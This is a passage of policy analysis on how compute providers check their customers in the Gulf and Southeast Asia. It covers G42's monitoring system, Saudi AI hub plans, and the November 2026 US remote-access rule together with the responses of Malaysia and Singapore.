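### The campus deal and G42's compliance system

During President Trump's visit to the UAE in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a technology framework and unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build the campus with American partners. The governments said they would jointly regulate access to the computing power and reserve it for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

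Those terms cover the providers but not their customers. If a Kenyan start-up rents chips on the campus from Oracle, which has approval, the public terms don't require Oracle to tell either government about the start-up. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* noted that the Trump administration had not yet disclosed crucial details of its Gulf deals and might not have settled them.

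In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the UAE's ambassador in Washington promised that Emirati buyers would work within a "Regulated Technology Environment", with regular audits and outside checks. G42, which runs this system, screens customers, bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centres and monitors the machines in real time, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). Changes in compute use can alert it to a customer who may be training a model large enough to raise security concerns. In effect, G42 says it can already detect the runs that a training-run report would cover, but it has not published a threshold in FLOP or said whom it would tell.

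In February 2026, G42 announced another system, a "Common Operating Picture" that would continuously show where American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that this was a voluntary pilot with "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications" (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*).

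G42 plans to track computing at the level of "tokens" but does not define the term. If it means the tokens in a model's training data, G42 could use the same formula as European developers and measure training more precisely than it could from an invoice. It would still need ordinary checks on who owns the customer.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes the system as a pilot that already gives "US partners" a live view. The US State Department was more cautious in April 2026, when it called the Regulated Technology Environment operational but said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the new system, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

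| Arrangement | Who checks customers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft-G42 agreement | Microsoft and G42 | Not public |
| US export licences for G42 | G42 | BIS, at least when G42 breaks a condition |
| Regulated Technology Environment | G42, with outside audits | Not public |
| Common Operating Picture (planned) | G42 | Unnamed "US partners" |

No published description names an Emirati office that would receive the records. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, so the government can presumably get the information it wants, but it has no published procedure for doing so.

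### Chips without licences

On 10 July 2026, BIS removed the licence requirement for AI chips sold to the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or BIS's approval to join the list. BIS considers each applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record", so good customer checks could help a company's application. But the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), does not require anyone to check or report cloud customers.

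The exemption applies only if every "end user" of the chips has approval. A company that only rents computing power probably does not count as an end user, because under BIS's 2009 opinion a cloud customer receives no goods.

This was a sharp change from October 2024, when a data centre that wanted validated status had to list its customers for BIS twice a year. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, pointed out that BIS had restricted Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centres through licence conditions that ended with the licences. They saw no new security commitments from the UAE in return, and no visible concessions on its ties with China or Russia. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, called some commentary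 on the rule inaccurate and argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security. The remote-access rule of November 2026 has since restored limits on Chinese rentals, this time in American law.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them, the two must become American companies or apply again. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. That would give the US government more power over G42's records. It would also be awkward for the UAE, because G42 would then come under the Cloud Act, a 2018 US law that can require American companies to hand over customer data held abroad. Semafor traces G42's security system to Emirati concern about that law.

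### Licensed and running

The Gulf's announced projects are much larger than the capacity known to be in use.

| Operator or site | Licensed | Known to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s by 2024, and 60,400 more in September 2025 | The first 21,500 by November 2025 |
| G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Number not public |
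| Abu Dhabi campus | Depends on the operator | First 200 megawatts still "expected" in late October 2026 |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025 | Some AMD systems by August 2026; number not public |

*US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) gives the November 2025 figures. At 40 per cent utilisation, 35,000 GB300s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, in about 37 days, assuming they are at least as fast as the B200s that Tencent rented in Japan.

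The UAE's embassy says the country had received its first batch of advanced chips under the partnership by May 2026, but does not say how many or who got them. The embassy expected 500 megawatts of the campus to open in 2026, but most other accounts give 200. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described the first 200 megawatts as a plan on 26 October. CSIS's figures for Microsoft's Emirati sites imply 500 to 600 H100s per megawatt, so 200 megawatts could power at least 100,000 of them. That many H100s would perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

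War has also changed the project. Iran named the campus as a target, and the UAE is replacing it with a network of smaller, protected sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), which cites Reuters. Inspectors would have more sites to visit, and the government would have a new reason to keep the locations secret. The change would have less effect on a rule based on customer records, since an operator can keep one customer list for all its sites.

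### Saudi Arabia: Humain and foreign law

Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, received its chip approval on the same day as G42. The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. It did not publish them, so whether Humain must report its customers or only account for its chips is not known. Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's July 2026 exemption, so BIS could still attach conditions to new licences for Humain.

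Humain already serves customers "in the Kingdom and beyond" on chips from the American company AMD, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October 2026 it announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems, including 50 megawatts for an American customer not named in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At CSIS's ratio, 50 megawatts could power 25,000 to 30,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in three to four months. No public rule requires Humain to tell the Saudi government who this customer is.

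If Saudi Arabia passed a KYC law, another of its plans could exempt some of the largest data centres. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let certain Saudi data centres operate under a foreign state's law. Foreign governments and companies could use Saudi land and electricity without putting their data under Saudi jurisdiction. The draft describes three kinds of hub.

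| Hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply | Effect on a Saudi KYC duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own purposes | The foreign state's, under an agreement with Saudi Arabia | It would not apply |
| Extended | The customers of a company that runs the site | The foreign state's, as far as the agreement provides | It would apply only if the agreement preserved it |
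| Virtual | Foreign customers of a provider in Saudi Arabia | The foreign state's, for the customers' data | Unclear; identity records might stay under Saudi law |

Suppose Saudi Arabia requires a report for every training run above 10^26 FLOP, and an American company runs an extended hub there under US law. A Brazilian customer uses the hub to train a model with twice that much compute. The Saudi requirement does not apply, and the United States has no general requirement to report such a run, so neither government learns of it. The US remote-access rule would not fill the gap because it is not aimed at Brazilian customers.

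Saudi Arabia could prevent this by putting customer checks and reports into each hub agreement. If the foreign state had its own KYC law, the hub could also support a parallel national scheme. A hub under British law, for example, could report to a British compute office. But the draft is meant to attract customers who do not want the Saudi government to see their data, so the kingdom would have to give up some of the privacy it is offering. In the UAE, G42 (2026) offers governments a commercial version of the same idea, called "Digital Embassies", in which they keep legal authority over their data wherever the machines are.

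Qatar signed a joint statement with Bahrain and the UAE at a Pax Silica summit, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Qatar does not appear to have published any terms on who may rent computing power in its data centres.

### What each side wants

The Gulf states' strongest reason to accept checks is that they have no source of chips on the same scale outside the United States. The UAE wants AI to produce 20 per cent of its non-oil economy by 2031. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes both countries' plans as a huge bet on Nvidia. G42 also buys from Cerebras and works with AMD and Qualcomm, which protects it against trouble at one supplier but not against US government restrictions, since all of these suppliers are American.

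Checks can also be good for business, because governments and banks may prefer a data centre with strict security, and American companies are more willing to invest in one that satisfies US regulators. Emirati officials told the CSIS researchers that they wanted a clear list of the steps required for better treatment, and that they were reluctant to loosen ties with China further until they had one.

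Those ties give the Gulf states a strong reason to limit the checks. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, with $82 billion of non-oil trade in 2023, and one senior strategist told the CSIS researchers that a complete break was "anathema". Bloomberg reported that G42's Chinese investments went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund overseen by the national security adviser, who also chairs G42. In Saudi Arabia, the venture arm of the state oil company Aramco joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. If Zhipu wanted to rent Saudi chips, a Saudi compute office would have to investigate a company the state had invested in.

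A cloud provider also loses revenue when it refuses a customer. At $5 per chip-hour, a customer renting 10,000 H100s for a year would pay $438 million. Even a legitimate customer may not want its plans on file with two governments, especially if one of them owns a rival AI company.

The US government wants to know who uses its chips, but its other aims in the Gulf have increasingly decided who gets them. In 2024, G42 had to cut its Chinese ties and accept strict conditions. The approvals of October 2025 followed an Emirati promise to invest in the United States. In July 2026, BIS cited the UAE's role in the war against Iran, and Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* (2026) described the chips as a reward for that role. A country has less reason to accept customer checks if it can get chips by offering something else.

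### Why a deal with Washington may suit them better

In a bilateral deal, a Gulf state gets chips directly in return for its promises. Under a common rule for all host countries, it would gain no advantage over its neighbours and would have to share records with a wider group, perhaps including regional competitors or China. It would also have to accept published standards that other countries could hold it to. FATF held the UAE to standards of this kind when it kept the country on its grey list from March 2022 to February 2024. By contrast, the UAE's negotiations with Washington have been private, and the resulting agreements name particular companies.

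The Gulf states' agreements mostly fit this explanation. The UAE's only known binding promise on KYC is in an agreement between two companies. Its framework with the United States is bilateral, as are Saudi Arabia's chip approvals. The one relevant multilateral text that the UAE has joined, the Pax Silica declaration, does not require customer checks. But these states have not had the chance to refuse a multilateral KYC rule for computing, because nobody has yet offered them one.

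There are signs that the Gulf states might accept a common standard. An official complained to the CSIS researchers that American requirements kept changing and said "as a partner we need stability". G42 has already paid for a compliance system and would gain if its competitors had to do the same, which explains why its executive wanted uniform rules. The company presents its monitoring system as a "replicable blueprint" for other Pax Silica countries. A common standard based on G42's methods would be cheap for it to meet, and probably more attractive to the UAE than rules written elsewhere.

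A voluntary system at one company is also a poor substitute for a national rule. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* reports a large expansion by Aleria, another Emirati company, partly in the United States. Aleria was not on BIS's July list, and G42's promises do not bind it. A short Emirati law could extend G42's checks to every large operator in the country and give the government a formal right to the records.

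### Can anyone verify the promises?

The CSIS researchers toured one of the data centres that G42 built for Microsoft. The companies told them its security matched normal American commercial standards, and the researchers found no evidence against this. They doubted that such standards would be enough against a determined state, and could not judge G42's controls without more technical detail.

A tour can confirm that a building has guards and locked server rooms, but not whether a customer is a shell company. To find that out, an auditor would have to sample customer files and retrace the owners from independent records. The public descriptions of G42's audits do not mention such a check. CEPA, another think tank, doubted whether the UAE would follow American security rules and considered the US agency that enforces them underfunded and understaffed. BIS has export control staff in the UAE,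 but they focus mainly on goods that traders might divert, such as missile parts. Leber and colleagues think the July rule left the US government with less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf than before.

Supporters of the deals reply that refusing chips would leave the United States knowing even less. If the UAE filled its data centres with Huawei chips, no American company would be working inside them and BIS would have no conditions to enforce. Microsoft executives also argued that customers who build their software on American systems would find it hard to switch, though the CSIS researchers doubted that this would stop a company as rich as G42 from switching.

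The reply is convincing for sites that American companies run. Microsoft knows its own customers, has staff on site and must answer to American courts. Even at these sites, the US government does not automatically see the customer list. The reply is weaker for data centres that G42 runs itself, because G42 both checks the customers and profits from them. It also assumes that China could supply enough chips to replace American ones, which Egan doubted.

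The United States could also make customer checks a condition of chip sales, instead of refusing to sell or selling unconditionally. It did this in 2024, and G42 accepted the checks. BIS could ask for them again when G42's approval expires in April 2027. It could also require G42 to send a list of its largest customers to both governments, which would give the UAE the start of a national scheme. BIS will lose that opportunity if G42 becomes an American company before the approval expires, because the July rule would then not require a new application.

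## The US remote-access rule of November 2026 and its reception in Singapore and Malaysia

BIS filed the remote-access rule on 16 November 2026. Since 19 November, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know the data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. An operator cannot tell whether this applies without finding out who owns its customers, so the rule brings a kind of identity check to countries that have not legislated for one. It does so without the bargaining with companies that wanted chips through which the United States obtained customer checks in the Gulf. Singapore and Malaysia had to decide within days how to respond.

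### What needs a licence

BIS attached one licence requirement to the customer and another to the destination.

The customer requirement applies when a data centre will supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers sales between two foreign countries and transfers within one, so a Malaysian dealer may need an American licence to deliver servers to a data centre in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster note that suppliers cannot use the usual exception for foreign products with only a small share of American parts. The rule does not ban these rentals, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

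The destination requirement applies to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips there, whoever will use them, and the commerce secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply. But BIS says the exemption covers only the destination requirement, so it would not allow Microsoft to rent a large number of those chips to a Chinese company.

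Several further provisions deal with less straightforward cases.

| Situation | Treatment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linked data centres | Capacity counts together if the sites share work and data as one system | 400 H100s for a Chinese customer in Johor and 400 in Singapore add up to 12.6 million TPP |
| Later change of use | The operator needs a licence even if it bought the chips for other customers | A European customer leaves and a Chinese one takes over its 2,000 chips |
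| Rentals that began before the rule | The operator must have a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027 | A Chinese company is two years into a five-year contract |
| Commercial recommender systems | No licence for the rental | An online shop uses the chips to suggest products |
| Chips already on their way | 30 days' grace, on certain conditions | A shipment left for Singapore on 18 November |

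The 90-day period is short because the operator must have the licence by the end of it, not just have applied. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it needs.

The exemption for recommender systems may be hard to police. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also trains AI models. A provider that cannot see what ByteDance runs on its chips would have to rely on the company's word, or on indirect signs such as traffic patterns, to tell the two uses apart.

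### How much computing power is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold of 12,000,000 is equivalent to roughly 760 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a customer would reach the threshold with about 330 chips, but training would take about the same time.

The known Chinese rentals are far above this threshold. If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are as fast as B200s, their combined TPP is roughly 80 million, nearly seven times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan have a combined TPP 45 times the threshold.

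BIS set the limit so low partly because it wants to control computing power that Chinese companies could use for "training or running" advanced models, including for military planning and cyberattacks. The rule therefore covers a company that uses 800 H100s to run a finished chatbot, though this use would never trigger a training-run report. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability, so small clusters are more useful than they were in 2023.

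BIS's description leaves some doubt about whether to count computing power separately for each customer or add it up across customers. It refers in one place to computing power supplied to "companies" from the restricted countries, and in another to "an entity". Suppose two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 500 H100s at the same site. Each has 7.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies raise this question in their comments to BIS, due by 19 January 2027. They also advise operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

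A larger weakness is structuring, which means splitting rentals to stay under the threshold. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s, or about 11 million TPP, from each of ten unrelated operators. Together the 7,000 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in six weeks. The developer would have to use training methods that need little communication between sites, and BIS might argue that the joint training had linked the data centres. But no operator would know about the other nine rentals or have a reason to apply for a licence.

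### Identity checks without a local law

Suppose a Singaporean company wants to rent 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP in total) from a Malaysian operator that is about to order them. The operator has to find out where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. BIS expects "robust due diligence" from data centres and chip exporters, including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the restricted countries. If the company belongs to a group in Shenzhen, the supplier needs a licence to deliver the chips for this rental.

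The supplier has its own reason to ask about the customer, because it breaks the rules if it ships chips knowing they will serve a Chinese company above the threshold. Ignoring obvious signs would not protect it.

Operators have to check a customer's ownership more than once. If the Shenzhen group bought the Singaporean company a year after the chips arrived, the operator would be giving a Chinese-owned customer access above the threshold and would then need a licence. This applies even to an operator that acquired the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, expects that every data centre in Singapore will have to audit its clients' direct and indirect ownership to rule out shell companies.

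The resulting check resembles the identity check in a KYC law but is narrower. The operator mainly needs to know which country a customer and its parent company belong to. It has less need for the directors' birth dates and passport numbers, which two governments would want in order to compare records and find a shared owner.

The test works less well for a customer that has no parent company, such as a company headquartered in Singapore that a Chinese investor owns personally. BIS wants operators to look for this kind of control, but the licence requirement depends on where companies have their headquarters, and an individual owner has no headquarters.

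### What the rule leaves out

The customer requirement covers only one group of customers. The table applies it to different rentals at a Malaysian data centre.

| Customer and rental | Licence needed because of the customer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, 1,000 H100s for training | Yes | 15.8 million TPP |
| Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company, same rental | Yes | The ultimate parent is in China |
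| Chinese company, 700 H100s | No | 11.1 million TPP |
| Chinese retailer, 5,000 H100s for product suggestions | No | Recommender systems are exempt |
| Indian developer, 50,000 H100s for a training run of 10^26 FLOP | No | India is not under a US arms embargo |

The Indian developer could finish its run in about two months without the operator having to report it to anyone. The operator might need a licence to import the chips because they are going to Malaysia, but that decision would be about the operator, whereas a government would have learned about the model from a training-run report.

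Even for Chinese customers, BIS learns little unless someone applies for a licence. An operator that turns a customer away doesn't need one, and the customer can try another operator. Chip suppliers file the monthly reports on exempt American companies, so the reports are likely to be more useful for tracking hardware than for identifying who rents it.

As with the earlier conditions of sale, host governments get no information from any of this.

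### Why the rule regulates the chip and not the rental

BIS still holds its 2009 position that renting out computing power is not an export. But export law does cover selling a chip, re-exporting it, or changing its use within a foreign country, and BIS based the customer requirement on these events. When a data centre in Johor reassigns chips from another customer to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips stay in the same rack. It can then require a licence without declaring that the rental itself is an export.

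This is an awkward way to regulate a service, because an owner whose chips were already serving Chinese customers before the rule has not bought, sold or moved anything since. That may be why BIS gave existing services their own deadline. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so an operator might challenge them.

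The customer requirement probably doesn't cover chips inside the United States either. BIS describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centres, and chips that an American manufacturer sells to a data centre in Virginia never leave the country. A Chinese company that could no longer rent chips in Johor might still be able to rent them in Virginia, though American investigators could easily reach it there.

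The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. BIS still has to process the licence applications and answer questions from operators abroad.

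### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give BIS power over rentals directly. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports and re-exports of sensitive items and their transfer within foreign countries. Under the amendment, the department could also control remote access to those items by foreign persons.

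BIS could then require a licence for a rental even if no chip had been transferred or put to a new use. This would give rules for existing services a stronger legal basis and could cover data centres inside the United States. It would also simplify enforcement, because to penalise an operator BIS would have to prove what the operator rented out and to whom, rather than what a supplier knew when it shipped the chips.

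The bill would not create a KYC scheme by itself, because BIS would have to write new rules. Those rules could require identity checks or training-run reports, or they could go no further than the November rule. The bill also would not give host governments a right to the information.

The Senate appears not to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. The bill will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it and win another vote in the House. The November rule may have made the bill seem less urgent, since the rule covers the foreign rentals that had caused the most concern.

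### Megaspeed

Much of the immediate pressure for the rule came from the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company. According to Garekar, it bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across Southeast Asia. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether it helped divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies the allegations and says it takes its obligations under US law extremely seriously. The case became a political scandal in November 2026 after news broke of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned on 12 November, four days before BIS filed the rule.

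On 24 November, the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on its trade blacklist. The three listed under Malaysia included Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local arm. American officials cited a "significant risk" that these three were involved in diverting advanced hardware to unauthorised users or uses (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

Public discussion of Megaspeed has confused smuggling restricted chips into China, which was illegal under US law throughout, with renting the same chips to Alibaba or Tencent from a data centre in Malaysia, which was legal until the November rule. Customs officers can look for smuggled chips by comparing import records with the machines at a site, but this check would not show whether a Chinese company is using those machines over the internet.

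Speedmatrix rents out computing power from data centres in Malaysia where it is a tenant. The companies that run those buildings may know Speedmatrix well but know nothing about its customers. A Malaysian KYC law would therefore need to bind whoever rents out the chips, not only the owner of the building.

The governments involved did not share information well. On 12 November, Singaporean authorities said that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the United States in a 2025 investigation of several companies, including Megaspeed. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal request from a foreign authority. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim confirmed on 13 November that neither Singapore nor the United States had made a formal request (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia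 says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Financial intelligence units have standard procedures under which Singapore could have sent Malaysia what it knew without being asked, but no such channel exists for compute providers.

### Malaysia: quick compliance, then doubts

Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips. In July 2025, after allegations of smuggling, the government began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. This requirement gives Malaysian officials legal grounds to stop a shipment to China, but it does not apply to a chip that stays in Johor and that a customer in Shanghai uses remotely.

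Teoh reports that Malaysian rules do not require data centres to disclose their end users. But Nvidia contractually requires its cloud partners to provide some KYC information and to limit their Chinese business to 49 per cent of the services they offer. Under that limit, a partner with 10,000 H100s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the level at which BIS now requires a licence.

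Malaysia's government changed its position on Megaspeed several times in November. Johari said Speedmatrix was not under investigation, but on 13 November his ministry denied that it had cleared the company. The ministry said its visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine monitoring and that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), a Reuters report, then described Malaysia as investigating the local unit. The deputy trade minister, Sim Tze Tzin, told Parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026).

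Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply and that the new rules would give investors "clear direction". The ministry would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects, some still under construction, once the United States had officially explained the requirements. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he wanted clarification on licensing and on services to third parties, where the customer requirement matters most. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports calls for guidance and support to help Malaysian companies deal with the licensing requirements.

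Johari also said that companies with customers from outside the United States might face more KYC checks by American authorities. He did not propose that Malaysia carry out such checks.

After the blacklisting of Megaspeed, the ministry had the Malaysian Investment Development Authority tell data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or otherwise serve the seven listed entities. Of Malaysia's measures, this comes closest to regulating who may rent computing power, but it does not require operators to verify their customers' identities. An operator can check its tenants' names against the list, but if the owners of a listed entity form a new company, the operator will not recognise them unless it investigates who owns that company.

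By early December, Malaysia's government was less willing to accept the whole rule. *The Straits Times* reported that the government agreed to it for American companies but not for investors from other countries. The newspaper also reported that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of Nvidia chip buyers so that it could enforce the restrictions. A government with its own register of large compute providers and their customers would already have had much of this information.

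On 6 December, Anwar told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions would affect them. He said tens of thousands of workers could be affected. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had discussed the restrictions with Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, and might raise them with Indonesia's president. He thought a common position among members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, would strengthen their arguments.

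### Singapore: fraud cases and "trusted access"

Singapore responded within hours of the American announcement. In a joint statement, two ministries said they were studying the rule, talking to affected companies, discussing the rule's scope with US authorities and exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies". The ministries did not object to the rule, but they also did not tell operators to comply with it, which Johari did two days later.

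They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with the country to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. This is more a warning about reputation than a promise to enforce American law. Singapore did promise to act against companies that break its own laws.

Singapore's enforcement record follows the same distinction. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would receive the machines. The servers had gone on to Malaysia. Lying to a supplier was already a crime, so Singapore could bring these charges without a ban on exporting Nvidia chips. Its wider investigation also concerns possible false declarations in server purchases, and involves Super Micro, an American server company with an office in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Department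 of Justice and the FBI had done little to help despite repeated requests, especially on Super Micro.

Fraud law could be useful for cloud rentals too. Singapore might be able to prosecute a customer that lies about its owners to obtain chips, but the operator first has to ask who the owners are. Before November 2026, an operator that preferred not to know could rent out the chips without asking, leaving no false statement to prosecute. The American rule gives operators a reason to ask about ownership.

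### The investment at stake

Malaysia has more to lose than most host countries. Approved data-centre investment rose from RM1.25 billion in 2021 (0.4 per cent of all approved investment) to RM95.8 billion in the first half of 2026 (43.9 per cent). In the first nine months of 2026, Malaysia approved 86 data-centre and cloud-computing projects worth RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion), though companies might not spend all of that money.

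People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Not all of that is AI computing. Some of it supports social media and online shopping, which may benefit from the exemption for recommender systems. The larger risk is to unbuilt data centres. The country's 117 projects have a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times the present capacity.

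A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". This is one anonymous person's estimate. The same source said that, to lock in the price, operators reserve more electricity than they may need, so some of that capacity might never have been needed.

Lenders reacted before BIS published the rule. Banking executives told Teoh on 13 November that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and might be delayed for up to six months. YTL Power, which runs data centres as a partner of Nvidia, had lost RM5.5 billion in market value that week as investors tried to judge its exposure to Megaspeed. The rule cannot have caused these losses directly, but uncertainty about what the US government would do was already costing investors money. This gives some support to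 Johari's argument that clear rules would help them.

The banks may also prove to be effective enforcers. One executive said that no lender would finance a company once the United States had begun investigating it. An operator that needs a large loan therefore has to satisfy its bank that it knows its customers, whatever Malaysian law requires.

### Arguments for and against the rule

The best argument for the rule is consistency. If the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, it makes little sense to control where chips are located but not who uses them. The rule also covers independent foreign operators without waiting for their parliaments to pass laws.

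According to Garekar, the hosts' main complaint is that the rule creates two tiers of operators. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can bring chips into Singapore without a licence, while Singaporean companies have to apply for one. The difference is hard to justify by customer risk, since a Chinese company's shell could approach Amazon as easily as a local provider. It may be easier to justify by enforcement, because an American company has more to fear from American courts. In both cases, the United States is asking host countries to accept a rule that favours American companies in their markets.

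The rule could also work against American diplomacy in the region. Singapore, a member of Pax Silica, is now on a list of countries with a high risk of diversion. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Anwar pointed out that Malaysia's exports to the United States are worth RM100 billion, so a threat against its other trade would be serious.

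The rule does much less to help anyone oversee AI development. It may prevent a Chinese company from training a model in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government still wouldn't know about a dangerous training run by anyone else. Even an effective restriction on Chinese customers is therefore a poor substitute for a duty to report large training runs.

### Is either country moving towards its own KYC duty?

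Neither Malaysia nor Singapore appears to have announced a law that would make compute providers verify their customers or report training runs. Malaysia's measures concern the movement of chips and a short list of blacklisted companies. Singapore has relied on its fraud laws and on talks with the US government.

Malaysia and Singapore already know which companies they would need to regulate, and both have some of the means to do it. Malaysia approves data-centre projects one by one, so it could make customer checks a condition of approval for new sites. Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to give major cloud and data-centre companies duties similar to those in Britain's cyber bill, including incident reporting.

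Because of the November rule, a national duty would also add less work for operators, who already have to investigate who owns their large customers. The Malaysian government could use those findings to answer some of its own questions about Megaspeed and similar companies.

BIS's summary of the rule sets out penalties for countries that tolerate evasion but no exemption to reward those that check customers themselves. A Malaysian know-your-customer law would not remove Malaysia from the list of five countries or free its operators from having to apply for licences. It might even cause trouble with China, because the Malaysian government would be collecting the names of Chinese customers under its own authority. China accounted for about RM38 billion of Malaysia's approved foreign investment in the first nine months of 2026.

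Singapore's request for "trusted access" could lead to an exchange in which it offers to verify large customers by law and share certain records with BIS, in return for the treatment that American operators receive. Malaysia would have good reason to seek the same terms, since Johor is across the strait from Singapore and a customer avoiding checks in one country could easily look for chips in the other. The common ASEAN position that Anwar wants could include matching checks, but his public remarks so far have been about protecting the industry in talks with the United States.
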